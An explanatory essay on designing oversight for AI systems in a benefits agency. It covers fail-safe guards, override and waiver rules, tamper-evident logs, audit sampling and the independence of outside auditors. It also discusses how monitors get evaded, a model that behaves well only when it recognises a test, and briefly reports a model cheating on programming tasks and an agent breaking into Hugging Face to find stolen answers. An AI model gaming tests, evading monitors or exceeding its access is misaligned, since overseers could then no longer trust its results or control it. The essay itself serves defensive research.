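A machine failure can raise the question of whether to suspend a constraint. If the postal record goes offline, for example, the guard cannot check whether a notice arrived. Whether the guard should then fail closed or fail open depends on three quantities.

Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked action is wrongful, *H* the harm if it is, and *D* the cost of delaying a proper one. Letting an unchecked action through costs *pH* on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Stopping is the better choice when

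```
pH > (1 − p)D
```

For the benefits agency, illustrative values are *p* = 5%, *H* = $2,000 for a family that misses its rent, and *D* = $20 for paying someone a little longer than the law requires. Letting a suspension through costs $100 on average and stopping it costs $19, so the guard should fail closed. The agency doesn't need to know *p* precisely, because stopping is better as long as more than about 1% of unchecked suspensions are wrongful.

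Suppose an AI system in an emergency department selects antibiotics and unlocks the drug cabinet. A guard normally checks each release against the patient's allergy record, but the record goes offline while a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is waiting. As before, suppose 5% of unchecked releases would be wrongful. A wrongful release would do an average of $50,000 of harm through an allergic reaction, and the delay would do $200,000 of harm. On average, letting the release through does $2,500 of harm, while stopping it does $190,000. The cabinet should open, and stopping would be right only if more than 80% of releases were wrongful. A nurse can also ask the patient's family about allergies, a worse check than the record but much better than none.

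The calculation depends on how long the check stays missing. If each day of delay costs the agency another $20 per case, stopping becomes the more expensive choice in an outage of six days or more. An agency that found the check inconvenient would then have a reason to leave it broken. Someone with authority should therefore have to order the switch to fail-open and sign for it, rather than the guard switching automatically after a week.

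The formula also gives equal weight to a dollar lost by the treasury and a dollar lost by a recipient. The treasury can absorb a $20 loss many thousands of times, but a recipient who is evicted may not recover. The case for stopping is therefore stronger than the comparison of $100 with $19 suggests.

### When the constraint is the mistake

Automatic protection can cause a disaster, as it did on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. A flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

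The pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor it used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know what was pushing the nose down. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down movements, but Boeing had removed that response for MCAS. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them. But the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

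Boeing later kept the protection but limited what it could do when it was wrong. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the column.

Unlike MCAS, which took actions, the agency's guard only blocks them. If it wrongly blocks a suspension, a payment continues, which is rarely an emergency. But a blocking rule can contain a mistake too. The agency's policy covers any action that makes a payment smaller or later, so if a recipient found a job and asked the agency to stop her payments, the guard would hold her request for 14 days while she ran up a debt she had tried to avoid. The people who wrote the rule were thinking of suspensions imposed on recipients and forgot the ones that recipients ask for.

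In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro, a professor of business ethics, would put most of the effort into preventing such mistakes. He argues that late human intervention is too slow and inconsistent to rely on in a crisis, and that if people use a cue systematically, designers should build it into the system. The confusion of the MAX crews, who had only minutes to act, supports his doubts about relying on overrides. But Boeing's engineers had years, and they still let a single sensor control the system. Better design reduces how often operators need to override a system, but it doesn't guarantee that they never will.

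Overrides can in turn improve the design. If supervisors at the agency override the notice rule 300 times in a month, and recipients themselves requested 280 of those overrides, the agency should amend the rule.

### A sound override and the federal version

A sound override has a named authority, a time limit, a record, and a later review by someone else. In the case of the 600 fraudulent claims, the director and the ombudsman would both sign an order that listed the claims and gave the reason. The order would expire after ten days, and the guard would then automatically enforce the notice rule again. The log would show which suspensions relied on the order. Within a month, a reviewer who had not signed it would check whether any of the 600 people were alive, and the agency would pay back anyone it had wrongly cut off.

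In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Agencies must also provide a fail-safe "when practicable", which leaves them to decide whether a system should stop or carry on.

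Each agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system. *Memo 25-21* (2025), as it appears in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, requires the officer to first determine in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The memo handles both authority and records well. The officer cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver, and must track all waivers centrally and report each one to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification.

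It is weaker on time limits. A waiver has no fixed end, and although the officer must certify every year that it is still valid, nothing limits the number of renewals. If waivers expired after 90 days, anyone who wanted to keep one would have to justify it again.

Later review is the weakest part of the waiver process. The officer who granted the waiver also decides whether to renew it, and the memo does not require OMB to approve or reject waivers. The same officer must also promote the adoption of AI across the agency. The officer acts "in coordination with other relevant officials", but none of them has to agree, so the officer can grant a waiver alone. The second ground for a waiver is also open to operational pressure, because an agency behind on its work can easily describe a slow safeguard as an impediment.

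The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has gone further. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in force since September allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions on uses such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the directive requires no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Those three safeguards are most of what makes an override sound. Bowman also told FedScoop that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule", but that goes too far as a general principle, since the 737 MAX needed a better off switch.

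The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting duties should still apply when the officer waives one of that memo's practices. Those duties may not cover waivers of the department's own prohibitions, which are arguably the waivers the public most needs to know about. It would be safer to require the consent of a body outside the officer's chain of command for any prohibited use.

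### Getting out without a waiver

Agencies have hardly used the federal waiver procedure. They had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for each high-impact system or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that most did not mention waivers in their inventories of AI systems. The Department of Energy, one of the few with a waiver in use, waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department did not class the tool as high-impact.

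The low number of waivers could mean that agencies complied. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only a minority were high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. Other agencies kept systems running without meeting the requirements or waiving them. The Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that two had no documented impact assessment, as ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

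Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, including two Microsoft Copilot tools at the Department of Energy and a records management system at the Environmental Protection Agency. Those decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant seldom determines anyone's rights. A change at Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, is harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the agency downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had entered. M-25-21 requires a public summary and justification for such determinations, so omitting the reason appears to breach the memo.

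The definition of "high-impact" can also change for all agencies at once. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI screening of résumés is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. But M-25-21 states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The office reasonably points out that an official who reviews the record does not rely mainly on the software, but an official with 400 applications may review only the 20 that the software ranked highest. The other 380 applicants would then lose the job because of the AI system, which would no longer need an impact assessment.

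Reclassifying a system also takes less paperwork than a waiver. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. For a reclassification, an official documents the decision for the chief AI officer, and OMB sees it only on request. A strict waiver procedure can therefore lead agencies to reclassify systems instead, which makes OMB less likely to see the decision. OMB could remove this incentive by requiring the same report for both.

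Nobody outside the agencies knows how often officials ask for waivers and are refused, because the memo requires reports only on waivers that the officer grants or revokes. It is also unclear whether people suffer more errors from a system while a waiver is in force. Agencies republish their inventories during the year, so researchers could compare successive versions to follow every high-impact use and record whether the agency complied, obtained a waiver, reclassified the system, withdrew it or let the deadline pass. Inspectors general could then take a sample from each group and count the wrong decisions.

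The correlation between keyholders' errors is just as poorly known, but an agency with two keyholders could measure it. Over a year, an auditor would mix 500 improper override requests with real ones, with the keyholders' general consent, and would cancel any improper request that both approved before it could take effect. If each keyholder wrongly approved about 50, independent errors would produce around 5 joint approvals, and a correlation of 0.6 would produce around 32. If the result were near 32, the agency should find a second keyholder with a different employer before paying for any new hardware.

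## Can outside checking be automated?

A short program could do some routine checks, such as comparing the guard's log with the bank's list of stopped payments every night. If an outside body ran the program, the agency could not postpone the comparison in a busy month. Much routine checking takes less work than a test in which an auditor plants 500 improper requests to measure two keyholders' errors, because the auditor has to design that test, run it and cancel its effects.

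### Four things to check

An outside body could automate checks of how the model behaves on tests, what the deployed system does, whether its safeguards work, and whether its records are intact. Each check needs different data from the agency.

| What the program checks | What leaves the agency | Who computes the result | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour on tests | The model's answers to invented cases | The outside body, which keeps the questions secret beforehand | The agency may not install the new version |
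| The deployed system's actions | A random sample of case records without names | The outside body, using postal and bank data | The agency restores the affected payments, and a high failure rate pauses all suspensions |
| The working of the safeguards | The guard's response to a forbidden request | The outside body, which sent the request | Suspensions stop until the guard blocks a similar request |
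| The integrity of the records | One short code each night | The outside body, which compares the code with the log | Investigators secure the log, and missing entries count as violations |

Tests take place before the agency installs a model, and they should run each invented case several times because a model's answers vary. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that one-shot audits miss much of the damage agents do. If a model wrongly suspends a payment in one run out of five, a single run misses the fault 80% of the time, while ten runs miss it about 11% of the time.

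A model can pass every test while supervisors stop payments from an office screen that bypasses the guard, so the outside body also needs a sample of actual cases. A guard that has blocked nothing for a month may have stopped working or had nothing to block. The outside body can check by requesting the suspension of a fictitious recipient who has had no notice. The guard should block the request, but if it doesn't, nobody loses money. The name and the type of violation should change each time, or the agency could set the guard to recognise the test.

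### Logs that show tampering

A *tamper-evident log* lets outsiders detect whether anyone has changed an old entry, though it does not prevent the change. It relies on fingerprints, the short codes that attestation also uses.

1. The guard writes an entry and computes its fingerprint.
2. For the next entry, the guard computes a fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it.
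3. At midnight, the agency sends the latest fingerprint to the outside body, which stores it with the date.
4. Months later, an auditor recomputes the whole chain from the log. If someone has changed a notice date from 3 March, every fingerprint from that entry onwards comes out different, and the last one no longer matches the outside body's copy.

The third step, keeping a copy of the log that the operator cannot reach, is easy to leave out. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes an AI system that works through a company's software tasks and links its records with fingerprints, so that a change to any single record shows up. But an operator who controls the whole log can change one record and recompute all the later fingerprints, which produces a consistent chain. Only the separate copy exposes the change.

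The chain also preserves false entries as securely as true ones. If an agent enters "delivered" for a letter that came back, an intact log proves only that the agent made that entry. Unrecorded events leave no gap in the chain, so the outside body still needs the bank's list to detect them.

### Checking records without collecting them

The agency's files contain medical details, debts and addresses. Sending them all to an outside body would create a second place they could leak from. A *privacy-preserving audit* lets that body check the rule while seeing very little of this data.

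1. Each night, the agency makes a short record of every suspension, with a case number, the notice's tracking number, the relevant dates and the caseworker's signature. It adds a random number to each record, so that nobody can work out the contents by fingerprinting likely guesses.
2. The agency fingerprints the records, combines the fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains. It sends only that one.
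3. The outside body then picks cases at random. The agency can no longer tidy up the chosen records, because any change would alter the fingerprint it has already sent.
4. For each chosen case, the agency discloses the short record and the fingerprints that connect it to the nightly one. With 10,000 records, that takes about 14 fingerprints.
5. The outside body confirms the connection, checks delivery with the postal service and applies the notice rule.

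When a check needs the full file, the outside body can send its program to the data. The program runs in a sealed part of the agency's server and releases only totals, and attestation shows that nobody has altered it. Totals can still reveal information about a person. If the program counts the late notices in a district and then counts them again without one household, the difference is the number of notices that household received, so the agency has to limit which totals are released.

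A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further by letting the agency prove mathematically that every record satisfies a rule without showing any of the records. This works for checking a 14-day interval, which a program can compute, but not for questions such as whether a caseworker considered the case. It also cannot show that the dates in the records are true.

### How many decisions to recheck

Suppose a share *p* of decisions breaks the rule, and the checker recognises a violation with probability *s*. One random recheck then finds a violation with probability *ps*. The chance that *n* rechecks find at least one is

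```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − ps)^n
```

For a rule that 0.1% of decisions break, the formula gives these results:

| Share of violations the checker catches | Random rechecks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 63% |
| All | 3,000 | 95% |
| Half | 3,000 | 78% |
| Half | 6,000 | 95% |

The benefits agency makes about 300,000 recommendations a month, so 6,000 rechecks cover 2% of them. At ten minutes each, they would take a person 1,000 hours, which is a practical reason to use software.

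The last two rows assume that the checker has a 50% chance of catching each violation. If it instead catches every late notice but misses every suspension that an agent has relabelled a "payment delay", a larger sample will find more late notices but no relabelled suspensions.

Finding no violations in a sample also doesn't show that there are none. Even if 3,000 error-free rechecks find nothing, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.1%, or ten people a day. If a fault affects only five people in the month, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. Where software can apply the rule, the agency should recheck every decision, and use sampling for checks that need a person.

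However, rechecking everything produces many more false alarms. Suppose the checker catches half of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful decisions. In a sample of 3,000, it would flag about 30 lawful decisions and one or two violations. Caseworkers who find that about 20 of every 21 flags are wrong will probably stop reading them carefully.

### What happened when pollution monitors became automatic

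Pollution control offers better evidence than AI on what happens when machines replace reports by interested parties. Chinese city leaders' careers depended partly on air quality, and their own officials reported the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what changed when China automated its monitors.

They used news reports to find the date when monitoring became automatic in each of 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations in total. They then compared reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, just before and just after that date. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. Automating a monitor should not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that earlier reports were too low.

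Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) estimates an average increase of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly 30% of the mean after automation. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of the cities, but the increase was statistically significant in only 33 cities. The jump on the day of installation could also reflect a difference in how the new and old instruments measure pollution. But Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities, which a change of instrument would not easily explain.

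Automating air-quality monitoring in China did not end the cheating. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how officials sprayed water near the sensors and, in Xi'an, stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government put six outside firms in charge of the stations. Cities then awarded more contracts to the firm assigned to monitor them, and afterwards the stations reported cleaner air while satellite measurements showed no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's gains in those cities, which suggests that outside checking is at risk when the checker can earn money from those it checks.

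Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, questions the satellite comparison. The satellite data cover squares 10 kilometres wide, so if a city moved its polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the air there would really improve while the satellite average stayed the same. Yang also argues that the reform still made manipulation more expensive, since a city now had to award a real contract. But there is direct evidence of some tampering in the city of Linfen, where people blocked air inlets and blew air at the sensors with fans, cutting the readings by 30% to 50%. Police detained 16 people, including staff of the outside firm.

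Evasion can also happen between readings. Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measured particles only one day in six, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and over 7% lower in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit. The gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, and sites with daily monitoring had no gap. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have contributed to the gap.

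The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) still considers the published schedule a risk. It reported that 35.7% of intermittent sites had worse air on average when they were offline. Some sites would show that pattern by chance, and the office found no evidence of malice at any particular site.

A monitor can also have gaps in its data on the days that matter. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. The US Acid Rain Program discourages such gaps at power plants, according to the environmental policy outlet Resources. If too many readings are missing, the regulator fills the gaps with the plant's recent maximum, so a plant gains nothing by switching its monitor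 off.

Officials can also exploit the location of monitors. China's water-monitoring stations detect only pollution from upstream, and officials' promotions depended on the readings. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* explains that this gave officials a reason to police factories just upstream of a station and neglect those downstream.

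### What carries over to AI

Automatic monitors made it harder to record false numbers, but officials who wanted better numbers could still manipulate the sensor, the schedule or the location. Similarly, the benefits agency could falsify the postal record that the guard reads, delay doubtful suspensions until after the monthly sample, or move them into a category that the checker does not cover. Random, unannounced checks would deal with the delays, and an Acid Rain rule that counts every missing record as a violation would remove the incentive to lose records.

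The satellites were useful because the people under suspicion did not control them. The bank's list of stopped payments and the tribunal's decisions on appeals could provide a similarly independent check on the agency.

Other features of air monitoring do not transfer to AI. PM10 is a physical quantity with an agreed unit, while "review by a caseworker" needs interpretation before anyone can measure it. Costs also differ. EPA data from 1993 put the annual cost of a particle monitor at about $21,000 when it ran one day in six and $41,000 when it ran daily, so regulators saved money by monitoring less often. Software that already checks a sample can often check every record at little extra cost. The 35% figure has no AI equivalent, since nobody has measured how far AI operators underreport violations.

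Air also cannot tell when someone is measuring it, whereas a model may recognise a test.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. A language model could also behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed it to. Invented test cases tend to be tidier than real ones, with no old correspondence in the file and one obvious temptation to break the rule, so a model may be able to tell them apart.

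Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and always follows the rule in those but breaks it in 1% of all other cases. The tests will show a violation rate of 0.2%. At the agency, where nothing looks like a test, the rate will be 1%, or 100 violations a day instead of the expected 20. More test cases of the same kind would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Copies of real cases are harder to recognise as tests. Randomly rechecking past decisions avoids the problem because the outside body chooses the cases after the model has acted.

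The test may be faulty. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and an error in the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour. On Ozer and Nti's contradictory programming tasks, a benchmark that counted only passed tests would have ranked GPT-5.6, which usually cheated, above the two Claude models that never did. A model can also get a high score by using stolen answers, which the OpenAI agent was looking for when it broke into Hugging Face.

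A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get almost everything right, so its scores no longer distinguish them. For example, neither Claude model cheated in 120 runs, but one could still be ten times as reliable as the other. Errors in the answer key also matter more when scores are near the maximum. If 30 of 1,000 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly without access to the key scores about 97%, and a score of 100% suggests that the model had access to it. Even with automation, an outside body would need to keep writing new questions and have people check the official answers.

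### Checkers that fail silently

A checker can also stop checking while it continues to report success. Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, describes an audit of what appears to be the software-task system from his other paper. The audit found seven critical failures that had left the system inoperative while it reported a healthy status. The system's own monitoring had detected none of them. Corrupted data had built up over 63 automated runs. An error in loading long lists had hidden 723 of the 726 open tasks from the component meant to work on them. Every confidence score had fallen to zero, which blocked all autonomous action.

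The author is describing his own system in a paper that recommends his own auditing method, so his account can't show how common such failures are. In his other paper, he claims 100% success over 152 runs, counting a run as a success if it never entered an unrecoverable state. A run that loaded only three of 726 tasks and then finished normally would therefore count as a success.

In *Silent Success*, Jeon (2026) explains how a check can pass without running. An automated gate decided whether a company could release new versions of its software for detecting faults in industrial equipment. Nobody had set up one of the databases the gate's tests needed, so neither of its two false-alarm checks ran, and only six of its eight consistency checks did. The gate ignored the tests that produced no result and found no violations among the rest, so it kept passing releases for about two weeks. The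 missing work made one run finish in only 48 seconds, which looked efficient.

Jeon fixed the gate by comparing the number of completed checks with the number expected and adding a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks a release. The gate failed on its next run. *Poster* (2026) presents ProofWeave, a design for continuously checking AI agents that follows the same principle. A run passes only if the record contains every required check, and missing evidence makes the result "indeterminate".

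In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) collected 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. In one case, an error page got into the agent's data, and the language model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face. Wu also found that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months. The collection includes only failures that the automated checks had missed for a time, so the 70% figure does not mean that people catch most failures of every kind.

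An automated reader could replace a human outside checker, but it can fail in the same way. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI observer that spent five days scanning only three jobs, all of them disabled, while its daily log recorded success. The observer also once reported that a complete document was cut short, because it had read only the first 2,000 characters and its extract stopped in the middle of a word.

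Moving the checker outside the agency does not fix these problems. If the agency's nightly file arrives empty, a carelessly written program at the outside body will report no violations. The outside body should publish every result with the number of records it expected and the number it checked.

### Validating the validator

Someone therefore has to test the checker, most obviously by breaking things on purpose. Wu now does this with each guard to see whether it raises an alarm. Jeon recommends including a test run in which every check fails to execute, because a gate that only counts violations will count none and pass the run.

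Planted faults show only whether a checker finds the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Calboreanu reports that reviewers of his system's code found all 51 flaws in a set built to test them. Even if those flaws were typical, this result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. If they were easier to find than real flaws, the rate could be much higher.

Another method, which biologists use to count animals, estimates how many violations two checkers have both missed. Suppose one finds 40 violations, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's violations, so its 30 are probably about half of all violations, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50, leaving about ten undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the checkers err independently. Two checkers built on the same language model may tend to miss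 the same violations, and the estimate would then be too low.

Nobody knows how well either method predicts a checker's performance on real violations. Researchers could find out at agencies whose decisions people can appeal. Separate teams would plant 500 violations at each agency over a year, without telling the checker's operators when. The researchers would then compare the percentage of planted violations that the checker caught with the percentage it caught of violations that a tribunal later confirmed. If a checker caught 95% of the planted violations but only 60% of the confirmed ones, planted violations would be a poor basis for certifying it. Not everyone appeals, so the researchers should also have people review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

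### Which results should stop a system?

An automatic stop protects people only if it counts the right failures. Calboreanu's system has a *circuit breaker* that escalates after three failures in a row, but corruption that the system doesn't count as a failure would never trip it.

The benefits agency could safely let a program block or reverse a single suspension, but stopping the whole system could cost more than it saves. Under the illustrative figures used for a missing check, if 0.1% of 10,000 daily suspensions are wrongful, a one-day stop prevents $20,000 of harm and costs about $200,000 in delayed lawful suspensions. As before, stopping becomes worthwhile when about 1% are wrongful.

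The agency might therefore stop all suspensions when a daily sample of 1,000 contains ten or more violations. This would almost never happen if the true violation rate were 0.1%, but it would happen on more than 99% of days if the rate were 2%. However, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of lawful decisions would produce about ten flags a day even if the agency made no mistakes, enough to shut the system down roughly every other day. The agency needs to know the checker's false-alarm rate before letting it stop anything. It also has to protect the checker's data, since anyone who could insert false violations could halt the system.

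Whether an automatic stop works better than a person who receives the same alarm is an open question. Researchers could test this at 40 benefits offices by planting batches of fictitious violations at random times. In half the offices, the alarm would pause suspensions automatically, and in the other half it would call a duty manager. If the managers usually paused the system within a few minutes, automatic stopping would add little. If they often waited until after the noon payment run, the agency should let the alarm stop the system and let the manager decide when to restart it.

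## What keeps outside auditors independent?

An organisation usually chooses its own outside auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. If the benefits agency's contractor had to buy its own audit, it would have a reason to prefer a firm that finds few wrongful suspensions. Even if nobody offered a bribe, audit firms would soon learn that favourable reports bring repeat business.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and thinks about leaving it out. An honest report raises the chance of losing the client by *d*, and the client's future business is worth *V*. A false report has a chance *c* of coming to light, which would cost the auditor *L* in penalties and lost work. On money alone, honesty pays when

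```
cL > dV
```

Suppose a client is worth $500,000 in future profit to an auditor, and honestly reporting a fault raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. A false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $5 million. On average, the honest report costs $250,000 and the false one costs $100,000. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 5% for honesty to be the less expensive choice. Many auditors would report the fault anyway, but a client that can choose its auditor doesn't have to hire them.

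If someone other than the client assigns the auditor, *d* falls towards zero. Rechecking the auditor's work raises *c*. Paying auditors more has mixed effects, because it gives them more to lose both from exposure and from annoying the client.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

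Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its air and water. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

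Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half in a control group, which kept the old system, and changed the rules for the rest:

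1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

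An auditor could not easily predict which readings the colleges would check. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would face an 89% chance that at least one of them would be rechecked.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants in the control group, without using the results to judge anyone. For particles in boiler smoke, only 7% of the readings from auditors hired by the plants were above the legal limit, compared with 59% in the rechecks. The auditors also placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean, while the rechecks found only 19% there.

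Across all pollutants, rechecks found 55.7% of control-group readings within the limits, while the audits reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this overstatement by 23.4 points, or about 81%, but did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of their particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Auditors reported differently under the reformed scheme because their incentives differed, not because honest firms were keener to join it. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each such firm's reports under the two sets of rules, those under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limits.

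### Did the air and water get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. Air pollution barely changed, and most of the difference came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although that estimate was only weakly significant.

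A few very dirty control plants account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because these plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also dirty, but the smaller figure is a useful lower estimate.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change. The reductions under truthful audits came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator seldom penalised smaller violations. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants more than ten times over.

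The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but that compares periods, not randomly assigned groups. The reforms probably depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose work wasn't rechecked could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients if plants chose their own auditors.

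Each year, about 30% of plants in the reformed group filed no audit, a share similar to the control group's, and the paper suggests that especially dirty plants may stay out of the audits. Better auditors do not help with an organisation that never submits to an audit. The two-year trial also could not show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. Chinese cities used other contracts to win over the air-monitoring firms assigned to them, so an assignment scheme for AI would need to stop auditors from selling anything else to the companies they audit.

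Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, though they warn that the estimate rests on strong assumptions. They also suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. This advice seems particularly relevant to AI, because a company training AI models is much harder to understand than a textile plant.

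### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, leaves the choice of auditor to each company. The one-page document describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts to hack other systems.
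2. An internal team tests whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The words "believe" and "should" count against the accord on the CFIUS test, but its ending is somewhat firmer. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord as saying the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But the accord doesn't specify what an audit must examine, so a company could keep that commitment with a very narrow audit.

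According to National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no testing method. It also doesn't require the results to be published, and it has no penalty for companies that ignore it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so the companies under audit may end up writing the rules for their own auditors.

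After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company that signed the AI accord would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor might use. The announcement did not name any auditors.

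Supporters see the accord as a start. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). National Law Review argues that leading AI companies have now endorsed the principle, familiar from banking and healthcare, that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. The accord also says that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A legislature could build on that by adding rules on independence while leaving the technical methods flexible, since detailed methods would soon go out of date. The companies would find it awkward to argue that outside audits are unworkable after signing the accord.

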